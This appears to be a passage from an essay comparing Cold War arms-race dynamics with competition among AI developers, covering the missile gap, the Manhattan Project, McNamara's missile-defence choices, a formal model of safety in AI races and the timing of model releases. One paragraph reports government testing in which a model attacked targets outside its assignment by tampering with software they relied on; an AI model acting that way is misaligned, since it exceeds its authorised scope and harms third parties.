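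On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected the company's metrics less than it had feared, and that he expected to end the code red by January. In mid-January, OpenAI announced that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so the delay to advertising, at least, was short.

### What OpenAI misjudged

OpenAI had little reason to misjudge Gemini 3's capability. Its researchers could use the model as soon as Google released it and compare it directly with their own unreleased one. OpenAI was also not very surprised by the release. The Information reported that Altman had warned colleagues beforehand that Google's progress could cause the company temporary economic difficulties.

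OpenAI had to estimate how many people would leave ChatGPT for Gemini, which depended on habit, price and whether ordinary users would notice the difference between two very good models. It had reason to fear losing users, because Google had reported that the Gemini app's monthly users grew from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. But by Altman's account, OpenAI overestimated the commercial effect of a capability that it had measured fairly well. For e to describe this mistake, x and y in the equations would have to stand for commercial strength.

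Altman's account is also not independent evidence. OpenAI was raising money and had reason to tell investors that Google had done little damage, and outsiders could not check its internal figures. The code red may also have worked. If a better ChatGPT persuaded users to stay, the small loss does not show that the original fear was exaggerated, just as Nitze's missing interceptors do not show that the Soviets never meant to build them. But ten days is a short time for product changes to have that effect, so the fear was probably exaggerated, at least in the short run.

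The error lasted a few weeks, compared with about four years for the missile gap, because a company can see every day whether its customers are leaving. In the stable example, an overestimate of 1 unit that lasts one month raises X by only about 0.04 units and Y by less than 0.001. Such a short error leaves little time for escalation, unless the company has used it to justify something hard to reverse, such as a long contract for chips.

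A closer parallel to the missile gap would be an estimate of a rival's unreleased models, or of the computing power the rival will have in two years. A developer cannot test those models or see their effect on its own sales until the rival releases them.

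## Whether better information about rivals slows a race

If rivals react to what they believe about each other, making those beliefs more accurate seems like the obvious way to slow an arms race. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, made the best-known case for this in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969), a *Scientific American* article. He thought recent American and Soviet decisions threatened to upset a stable military balance and leave both countries less secure. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he called reducing uncertainty about an adversary's intentions and capabilities "a sine qua non to curtailing the arms race".

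### Why uncertainty might feed a race

Planners who are unsure what a rival has tend to prepare for more than they expect it to have. In December 1962, Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that estimates of how many nuclear weapons the country needed were very uncertain. He advised Kennedy, in a transcript quoted by Arms Control Wonk, to "take that requirement and double it and buy it".

Preparing for more than the best estimate produces extra weapons even when both sides' best estimates are correct. In the stable example, if each side prepares for 1 unit more than its best estimate, both settle at 3 instead of 2, just as they would if each overestimated the other by 1 unit. If better satellites let them cut that margin to 0.1, both settle at 2.1. In the missile gap, by contrast, the best estimate itself was too high.

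New weapons were about to make the uncertainty worse. Satellites could count missile silos, but they could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries were developing missiles that carried several. Wohlstetter, who opposed this school of thought, summarized its reasoning that a country planning to destroy its rival's weapons has to guess how many there will be, while one that only wants to be able to destroy cities needs to know little about its rival, because cities stay where they are.

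Wohlstetter cited a 1958 National Planning Association study as an example of where that reasoning led. The study supposed that the Soviets would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might drive the West to build half a million missiles. Wohlstetter replied that half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product, so the government would have given up long before. He also thought that accurate information could encourage building, since a side that expects its rival to do nothing may be tempted to act.

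Rathjens calls information a sine qua non, meaning that it is necessary but may not be enough to end the race. Rivals may need it to agree on limits, because neither will accept a limit that it cannot check. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, they relied on satellites to check compliance. A stronger claim is that rivals build less once they know the truth, even without an agreement. The missile gap is evidence against this claim, because the American programme barely shrank after satellites disproved the gap.

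### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a harder test of the stronger claim, because the rival, Germany, turned out not to be racing. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army began to fund research on it the following year. In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme, but the Americans did not know this.

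In late 1943 the US Army set up the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies through Europe and look for German nuclear scientists and their papers. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist, in Strasbourg. The papers convinced Goudsmit that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The Germans had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done two years earlier. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany was making no large-scale effort.

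General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. He got it in April 1945, when the Alsos mission reached the Germans' last experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in south-western Germany. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction either. Germany surrendered on 8 May. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July and dropped two more on Japan in August.

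The news from Strasbourg came about eight months before the test, but the work did not slow down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left at the end of 1944 because the German threat had been his reason for joining, but hardly anyone followed him.

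By then the project had other purposes. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, two months before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that Groves had said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though this claim rests on Rotblat's memory alone. Most of the money had gone into huge plants that were just beginning to produce uranium and plutonium, so stopping would have saved little and left the government with nothing to show for the expense. In Richardson's terms, the project began as a reaction to Germany, but by 1944 the independent drive was enough to finish it.

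Earlier information might have done more. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter had alerted Roosevelt to the danger, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). But nobody, including the Germans, could have known this in 1939. The best time for a correction was probably the summer of 1942, when Germany had made its decision and the Americans had not yet built their plants.

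Information about the American project had the opposite effect on the Soviet Union. American physicists began to withhold their fission research around 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap in the journals and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. Spies later supplied technical details, which Emery-Xu and colleagues think probably saved the Soviets a year or two. Rathjens's argument is about knowing how much a rival has, but the sources that reveal this may also reveal how to build it.

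### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Better information could also affect how carefully rivals work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI, on the assumption that this AI would be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, x, a random number between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins.

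The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Giving up every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, capability usually matters more than skipping precautions.

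Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and μ is 2. In equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium safety level depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/2, and winning is worth s more than losing, so the expected gain is sε/2. The expected harm is ε/2, because half the time the team would have won anyway and has now made its own AI more dangerous. The gain can never exceed the harm, so both teams take full precautions and there is no risk.

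If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. Weak teams take more risk because they seldom win and so have less to lose from making a win more dangerous. The overall probability of disaster rises to one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.8 and team B has 1.5. B minds A's success as much as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping nearly all its precautions, which would raise its score to almost 1.5. A therefore needs a score of 1.5 to be sure of winning, so it cuts its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If A had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.9, with a 10% chance of disaster. If it had learned that B's capability was 0.8 or below, it could have taken full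 precautions. For a team as strong as A, learning a rival's capability can therefore lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points if the rival is weak, or raise it by 60 if the rival is close.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
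| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous win requires both to be weak, because otherwise the stronger and safer team wins. When capabilities are public, a dangerous win only requires the teams to be close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public information looks worst in the third row. The order reverses in the last row because enmity is lower. A team that is slightly behind would then rather let its rival succeed than risk a disaster, so the leader has less reason to compromise on safety.

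The number of teams also matters. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from about 10% to 22% if capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, the same change lowers the probability from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

In this model, total ignorance is never worse than private or public information. Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance described AI research in 2013 fairly well, since teams knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI would be. It does not describe developers who now test every model on the same benchmarks as their rivals, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

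### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the Armstrong model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck, and replaced it with a probability. Two states compete for a powerful military technology. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, a 65% chance if m is 6 and a 99% chance if m is 50. The Armstrong model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

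A race in which states don't know even their own capability is still always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. But whether public information is more dangerous than private information now depends on m. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous when m is above about 6, and private information is when m is lower. When m is close to zero, states gain almost nothing by cutting corners, so they take full precautions whether information is public or private.

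Public information becomes safer faster as m falls because rivals that know they are close gain much less from cutting corners, and both become more careful. A state that is far behind can also see that it has little to gain. If capabilities are private, a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too, so it wins by luck more often.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. For example, suppose winner and loser contribute equally to safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability. Their formula then gives a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner matters, provided the winner-only level was below the maximum. Their model has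 two competitors, while Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams.

They advise making capabilities public in the early stages of research, when success is uncertain, and keeping them private in the final stages. This advice is hard to apply because competitors have to agree on which stage they are in. Believing that success is near and certain could itself make the race more dangerous. They cited media excitement about large language models as an example of possibly unfounded hype, but that example looks less convincing after three years of rapid progress.

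The historical cases in the paper fit the model less well than the simulations do. The paper suggests that the Soviets might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles they had, which is doubtful given how little the satellite photographs changed American plans. South Africa is a better example of secrecy preventing a race. It had built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting others to do the same, though few of its neighbours could have. The paper also treats the July 1945 atomic test as a sign that competition had eroded safety, because Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But his colleagues had calculated that this was very improbable, and Germany had already surrendered.

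Neither model can show whether information slows a race in the ordinary sense, because both fix capability at the start, so a competitor cannot hire more researchers after learning that a rival is ahead. The models do show that information can make competitors more careless, an effect that would not appear in a count of weapons or model releases. They also take the information as given, whereas real developers choose what to reveal. Fudenberg and Koh examine that choice in their work on hidden capabilities.

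They also leave out agreements, and the weaker reading of Rathjens depends on those. Armstrong and colleagues noted that teams could agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium allows, and that secrecy would make it harder to build the trust this requires. So even if information makes two rivals more reckless when they don't cooperate, they could still need it to agree to stop racing.

### What rivals could learn about Mythos Preview and Astra

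AI developers have unreleased models that rivals know only partly about. Anthropic gave a restricted group access to a preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026. OpenAI discussed GPT-6 Astra publicly before releasing it. In both cases, rivals had to estimate how far ahead the other company was without being able to use the model freely.

Outside evaluations gave rivals only a partial measure of Mythos Preview's capabilities. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks cannot measure them well. A rival whose own unreleased model also exceeded 16 hours would have learned that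 both were strong, but not which was ahead or by how much. In the formal models, the size of the lead determines how much safety the leader gives up.

OpenAI's early statements about Astra were more about danger than performance. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of capability under its safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed that level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. Rivals had 27 days' warning that a very capable model was coming. They can learn from such an announcement that a model has crossed a threshold, but not how far above it the model is or how the developer got there.

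System cards, in which developers report their safety tests, have a similar limit. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A rival could use this to judge the model's abilities in one field, but would learn much less about how to reproduce them.

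Wider access did not remove all the uncertainty about Astra. On the day OpenAI began releasing the model, ARC Prize gave it two scores on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar, puzzle-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A rival that saw only the higher score could greatly overestimate how far ahead the model itself was.

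Some information came only from evaluators with special access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Rivals could not have measured this with the public version, which refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A finding like this could lead them to test their own models for the same behaviour, a reaction that would reduce risk.

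How rivals actually responded is harder to establish. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra's release began. The dates are compatible with Anthropic changing its timing in reaction, but only its plans from before the warning could show whether it did.

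## Reaction to moves a rival has not yet made

Rivals sometimes respond to moves they expect from each other but have not yet seen, which is called anticipation. A government that needs five years to build a weapon must decide now what it will need in five years, so it has to guess what the other side will have by then. How far ahead a side must look depends on its lead time, the delay between deciding to build something and having it.

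Suppose Y has 10 missiles and adds 2 a year, and X needs five years to build anything. X therefore prepares for 20 missiles. If Y speeds up to 4 a year, X prepares for 30, although Y still has only 10. Adding 2 missiles a year to Y's building rate has raised the number X prepares for by 10. When lead times are long, a small or false sign of acceleration can produce a large reaction.

Richardson's equations can include anticipated moves if each side reacts to what the other will have after a lead time L, assuming that the other keeps building at its present rate. X then responds to y + L·dy/dt instead of y. When both sides have the same coefficients, the equilibrium is unchanged, but the combined total moves towards or away from it faster by a factor of 1/(1 − kL). In the runaway example, where k is 1.2, a lead time of half a time unit raises the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.5. The formula applies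 only while kL is below 1. Above that, each side would answer the other's growth with more growth of its own, and no rate of building would satisfy both.

### When the reaction comes before the action

A side that anticipates a rival's move can react before the rival makes it. Suppose Y intends to have a missile defence in 1972 and needs two years to build it. X learns of the plan but needs five years to build a missile that can get through, so X orders its missile in 1967 and Y orders its defence in 1970. X is reacting to Y, but someone who compares only the order dates could conclude that Y built the defence because of X's missile. If Y drops the plan in 1969, X will have reacted to a defence that was never built.

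Dates alone therefore can't show who reacted to whom. It helps to know what X's planners wrote about Y when they placed the order, though they may have used the forecast as an excuse for a missile they wanted anyway. It helps more to know whether they changed their plans when the forecast changed.

### McNamara's "action-reaction phenomenon"

The best-known statement of the theory, by US defense secretary Robert McNamara, covers anticipated moves as well as actual ones. On 18 September 1967 he told news editors and publishers in San Francisco that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's plans whatever either of them intended. In the passage that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, he said that "actions – or even realistically potential actions – on either side" would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled an arms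 race.

The words "realistically potential" cover weapons that a rival could build but has not. In an abridged text of the address, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara says, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". The further ahead planners look, the worse the worst plausible case becomes. A longer lead time can therefore produce a larger reaction even if nobody's best estimate of the rival has changed.

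Including reactions to moves a rival has not yet made makes the theory harder to test. Albert Wohlstetter, whose count of forecasts had shown that American officials often underestimated Soviet missiles, called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology". His criticism is partly fair here, because an advocate of almost any weapon can think of a Soviet move that would justify it. The theory is definite enough to test only if planners name in advance the move they expect, and drop their response when that move stops looking likely.

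In his San Francisco speech, McNamara announced a limited American missile defence, which he presented as protection against China, and argued against a much larger one aimed at Soviet missiles. Missile defence is a good test of anticipation because he had written down his expectations the year before, in two papers of late 1966. Both are titled *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. One covers missile defence, and the other covers the strategic forces he wanted for the next five years.

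### What the Soviets were building

The Soviet Union was building two defensive systems, and the Americans understood only one of them. It was putting up complexes about 45 nautical miles from the centre of Moscow, each with 16 launchers for the Galosh, a large missile designed to destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere. McNamara reported that work was under way on six complexes. They could all be ready by 1970 or 1971, with 96 launchers in total.

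The Moscow system's local radars turned mechanically to follow their targets. The United States had abandoned such radars for missile defence because they could track too few objects at once. American intelligence thought the system would work well against a small attack by existing missiles but could not cope with a very heavy one.

The other system, which the Americans named Tallinn, stretched across the north-western approaches to the Soviet Union. They had identified at least 22 complexes, most with 18 launch positions, or about 400 positions in all. Intelligence analysts disagreed about its purpose. The layout and radars suggested a defence against high-flying bombers. But the main American bomber, the B-52, could fly in low, where the system would be useless, and some analysts found it hard to believe that the Soviets would spend so much on the wrong threat. They concluded that Tallinn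 must have at least some use against missiles, but it turned out to be an anti-aircraft system.

In 1966, the potential of both systems mattered more than their existing capabilities. McNamara admitted that the Americans could only guess at the eventual scale of the Soviet effort, but wrote that they had to assume in their planning that the Soviets would have some sort of missile defence around their major cities by the early 1970s, partly because the Soviets had long spent heavily on defence. A full deployment would have cost the Soviets $20 billion to $25 billion.

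The table compares what the Americans saw, what they prepared for and what appeared.

| | Soviet interceptors or launchers |
|---|---|
| Six complexes under construction at Moscow, late 1966 | 96 by 1970–71 |
| McNamara's projection for mid-1976 | 800 to 4,750 |
| Heavier defence that McNamara wanted to hedge against, fiscal year 1972 | 4,275 |
| Missiles installed around Moscow, about 1969 | perhaps 75 |
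| Limit under the 1972 treaty, after its amendment in 1974 | 100 |

The figure of 75 comes from TIME's *The ABM*, which also mentioned reports that the Soviets planned to spend $25 billion on more than 5,000 Galosh missiles. McNamara's own estimate for a full deployment had the same sum as its upper end, so the "plan" may have been an American projection that people had begun to repeat as a Soviet decision. The public had treated the missile gap forecasts as predictions in much the same way.

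Many years later, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, McNamara called the expectation a "reasonable--but perhaps incorrect--assumption". He recalled that it arose because nobody could see why a country would put a defence around only one city.

### Why the United States chose multiple warheads

The United States responded by putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). They strain a defence because a single missile can launch several warheads, and the defender needs at least one interceptor for each.

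The United States had earlier planned to use decoys and chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse radar), and had spent about $1.2 billion on such devices over five or six years. A decoy is worthless once the defender can tell it from a warhead, and the attacker may not find out until the war begins. An extra warhead requires an interceptor even if the defender has identified it. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, there was some doubt that decoys would work, but no doubt that a heavy attack with multiple warheads would overwhelm any defence then possible.

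McNamara asked Congress for money to speed up the new missiles before anyone knew how far the Soviet defence would extend. In late 1966 he recommended deploying them, with Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines and 400 Minuteman III missiles, carrying three warheads each, by fiscal year 1972. He projected that by mid-1976 the United States would have 1,683 long-range missiles carrying 6,931 warheads, or about four on each. Those warheads would have outnumbered even the largest defence he projected.

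The United States hurried because of Poseidon's lead time. McNamara expected the missile to be available in the summer of 1970 at the earliest, even on the faster schedule. The Moscow system was due to be complete by 1971. If the Soviets had begun to copy it at other cities and the United States had waited for proof, American missiles might have been unable to get through for several years.

A side can also deal with a long lead time by paying to shorten it. McNamara considered a fleet of missile ships disguised as merchant vessels, of which ten would have cost $1.4 billion over five years. Spending about $86 million early on the slowest parts would have kept open the option of buying the ships on the same schedule as new submarines. He decided that even this was unnecessary for the time being, but a side that buys such an option can wait longer to see what its rival does, and loses only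 the early spending if the rival does nothing.

### Why they were deployed without the defence they were meant for

The first Minuteman III missiles entered service in 1970, and Poseidon followed in 1971. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two defended sites, one for its capital and one for a missile base. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The Soviets kept Moscow, and the United States chose a missile base in North Dakota, according to the National Security Archive. On McNamara's projection, the United States would have about 69 warheads for every interceptor the Soviets were now allowed.

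The United States did not shrink its missile programme when the forecast of Soviet defences fell. It carried on with Poseidon and eventually deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles, 150 more than McNamara had recommended when he was preparing for thousands of interceptors. Deployment after 1972 therefore looks only weakly connected to Soviet defences.

One argument for installing the new warheads is that the Soviets might still have built a national missile defence, as forecast. Either side could leave the treaty on six months' notice, and the Americans would have needed years to replace hundreds of missiles. But the Soviets would also have needed years to build the defence, and the Americans would have seen the construction. This was a better argument for keeping the warheads ready to install than for installing them.

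McNamara had also been hedging against a worst case for the early 1970s, in which the Soviets combined a heavy missile defence with multiple warheads on the SS-9, their largest missile. The warheads could destroy many American missiles in their silos, and each surviving missile would have to do more. In 1966 the Americans had seen no sign of such a programme, and McNamara warned that they might not see one until about three years before the Soviets deployed it in strength.

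The Soviets did deploy multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, several years after the Americans. The dates fit two explanations, and both may be partly right. The Americans may have been reacting to warheads they expected the Soviets to deploy, so that the reaction came before the action, or the Soviets may have been copying the Americans, in which case the United States brought about the threat it was preparing for.

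Multiple warheads also let the Air Force and the Navy cover several times as many targets without buying more missiles, whatever the Soviets did about defence. McNamara had said in San Francisco that if a weapon works well, many people will push to buy far more of it than the country needs, and he called this pressure a "mad momentum". It is an independent drive in Richardson's sense, which fits poorly with McNamara's claim that reactions fuel the race.

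The American response, multiple warheads, may have helped persuade the Soviets that interceptors were pointless. The absence of a Soviet national missile defence therefore does not prove that McNamara was wrong to expect one.

### The thick defence that the United States did not build

Anticipation led McNamara to the opposite conclusion about defending American cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, which used long-range interceptors to cover the whole country and short-range ones to protect particular cities. McNamara examined a version with short-range interceptors for 25 cities and a heavier version with them for 50. He estimated how many Americans would die in 1976 if the Soviet Union attacked first, with and without a Soviet response to the American defence.

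| American programme | Investment cost | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if the Soviets respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No city defence | – | 100 million | – |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The smaller system would save 85 million lives in such a war if the Soviets did nothing, but McNamara thought that assumption very unrealistic. The Soviets wanted to be able to devastate the United States even after an American first strike, and he calculated that either version of Nike-X would take that ability away. They could regain most of it by deploying 200 mobile missiles against the smaller system or 650 against the larger.

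The Soviets might also be able to offset the defence cheaply. If they thought that killing 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they would have to spend $1 for every $4 the United States spent. For 44 million, the two sides would spend equal amounts, and for 66 million the Soviets would spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. The argument therefore depended partly on how much destruction Soviet leaders thought they needed, which McNamara could only guess.

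He wrote that the defence would not reduce the damage in any meaningful sense, but by his own numbers the 50-city version would still have saved 25 million people after the Soviet response. He might have answered that the Soviets could always add more missiles. In San Francisco he predicted that a heavy defence would give them a strong motive "to so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage", according to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*.

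McNamara responded to one expected Soviet move by building and to the other by holding back, because he thought only the second depended on what the United States did. He expected the Soviets to defend their cities regardless, so waiting would only have left the Americans unprepared. He expected the extra Soviet missiles only if the United States built a thick defence, so he could avoid them by not building it. Anticipation therefore encourages a side to move early when it thinks its rival will act anyway, and to hold back when it thinks the rival's action depends on its own.

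A side can easily mistake one situation for the other, because telling them apart requires knowing how the rival thinks. McNamara assumed that the Soviets reasoned about deterrence much as he did. At the June 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, he explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilizing. *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021), a collection from the National Security Archive, describes Kosygin as "bemused". Soviet leaders accepted strict limits on missile defences five years later, either because the argument had persuaded them or for reasons of their own.

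### The thin defence against China

The limited missile defence that McNamara announced in San Francisco was itself a response to Chinese intercontinental missiles that did not yet exist. China had tested a missile with a range of 400 miles, and McNamara did not expect it to have an operational intercontinental missile before the mid-1970s. The United States could finish a limited defence by 1973. He estimated that such a defence would keep American deaths below two million if China had 75 missiles, and might prevent them altogether if it had no more than 25.

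China did not deploy a missile that could reach most of the United States until about 1981, eight years after an American defence would have been finished if built on schedule. McNamara had already used Nike-Zeus, a system the Army wanted to deploy in 1959 for $13 billion to $14 billion, to illustrate the risk of building too early. He wrote that if the government had agreed, it would have had to tear out and replace most of the system almost before it was working, because better radars and interceptors had been developed.

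He also worried that the thin system would grow. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, quotes him warning that "pressures will develop to expand it into a heavy Soviet-oriented" one. According to TIME's *The Missing Card*, Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opposed a thick defence because he feared a new spiral, but approved of a thin one, which he hoped would lead to negotiations. Both men judged the system by the reaction they expected it to cause, but disagreed about what that reaction would be.

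### Releases just before or beside a rival's

AI developers also act on what they expect a rival to do. According to some reports, OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because it feared another company would release a chatbot first. The clearest cases are releases that come immediately before a rival's, or on the same day.

OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened I/O, its annual conference for software developers. Google had published the date well in advance, so OpenAI knew when its rival would make announcements, though not exactly what they would be. OpenAI also demonstrated a new voice feature that most subscribers did not get until September. It probably had some reason to show the feature on that date, months before it could supply it, and Google's conference is an obvious candidate.

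On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Unlike Google in 2024, neither company had publicly announced a date. One may still have learned of the other's plans, since customers, journalists and cloud providers often know about a release in advance. They may also have chosen the day independently.

Releasing a model before a rival does has some commercial advantages. Journalists have limited attention, and a model that was the best available for even one day gets some coverage for it. The rival's presentation may also be out of date before it starts, if its charts compare the new model with last month's models. A developer that releases a few hours after its rival can compare its model with the one that has just come out.

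Same-day releases can easily be timing reactions but hardly pace reactions. A developer that hears about a rival's plans can announce a finished model a week early, but it cannot train and test a frontier model in a week. Whatever OpenAI and Anthropic knew about each other in early February 2026, both models must already have been close to completion.

A developer could have sped up in reaction to a rival long before the rival released a model, without the release dates showing it. A developer that expects a rival to have a much stronger model in two years has to order chips and power now, so its reaction begins when it hears of the rival's funding or data centres. Two companies that sped up in this way might release on the same day or six months apart.

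### How many coincidences to expect

Some releases will fall close together by chance. Suppose two developers each release six models a year on random days, and count a coincidence whenever one developer's release has a rival release within three days either side. The window is seven days long, so it contains an average of 7 × 6/365, or 0.115, rival releases. The chance that it contains at least one is

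1 − e^(−0.115) ≈ 0.11.

A given release therefore has an 11% chance of falling close in time to a release by the other company. With six releases a year, the first developer can expect about 0.65 such coincidences a year, or roughly two every three years, even if the companies ignore each other.

Releases on exactly the same day are rarer. If every day were equally likely, the same two developers would share a release day about once every ten years. But companies seldom release models at weekends. The average gap between shared days would fall to about seven years if they used only the 250 or so working days in a year, and to just over four years if they used only Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays.

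The 5 February releases therefore look unusual for one pair of companies chosen in advance, but nobody chose this pair in advance. Six developers make 15 pairs. If each developer makes six releases a year, chance alone would produce one or two same-day pairs of releases a year across the industry and about ten pairs within three days of each other, so someone looking for a striking coincidence would usually find one.

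The result also depends heavily on what counts as a release. If both developers double their releases, the expected number of shared days quadruples. At 20 releases a year each, which is possible if small models and updates count, two developers would share a release day about once a year. A fair count needs a rule for which models to include, fixed before anyone looks at the dates.

The GPT-4o case is harder to dismiss in this way, because Google holds its main conference only once a year, on a publicly known date. If OpenAI released six models a year on random working days, it would have about a 2% chance of releasing one the day before the conference opened. Including the opening day raises this to 5%. Considered alone, this is fairly strong evidence of deliberate timing, but it is weaker if one also counts other companies' events that OpenAI could have pre-empted that year.

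A better test would compare events that developers had announced in advance with releases that came without warning. If rivals are deliberately pre-empting announced events, more of their releases should fall in the days just before an event than just after it. There should be no such excess before a surprise release, unless the date had leaked. Shifting each developer's calendar by random numbers of whole weeks, to preserve the days of the week, would show how many close pairs of releases to expect by chance. Researchers would also need to account for shared causes, since companies may release at the same time because they avoid the same holidays or because new chips reached them together.

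Even a clear excess would show only that developers pay attention to one another's release dates. Evidence about pace would have to come from developers' internal plans and orders for computing power, and from whether they revised these when their view of a rival changed. A developer worried about speeding up its rivals would also need to know which of McNamara's two situations it was in. If rivals have already ordered chips because they expect its next model, delaying that model by a month does not cancel the orders.

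## How much of a build-up is reaction at all

A developer that orders chips years ahead may be preparing for a rival's next model, or it may want them for its own customers. Richardson's equations have separate terms for reaction and independent drive, but a budget combines them in a single number. Researchers have tried for decades to separate the two for armed states, and have mostly found less reaction than the phrase "arms race" suggests.

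### Where independent drive comes from

*Deterrence and the Arms Race* (Kugler, Organski and Fox, 1980) described a school of researchers who held that each year's military budget depends mainly on the previous year's. In this view, officials start from the previous allocation, the services and their suppliers push for more, and competition for limited money keeps the increases small. Kugler and colleagues expected foreign rivals to matter as well and wanted to measure how much each influence contributed. They thought the answer was also relevant to nuclear deterrence, because if fear of the other side's weapons keeps the peace, that fear should also make each side build in response to the other.

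Rivalry between the armed services is one internal pressure. In 1974 Congressman Les Aspin said that the Defense Department's real competition was "the Army vs. the Navy" and never the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter, who quoted him, accepted that such rivalry mattered but denied that it necessarily makes budgets grow, because other officials compete for the same money and some have the job of cutting spending.

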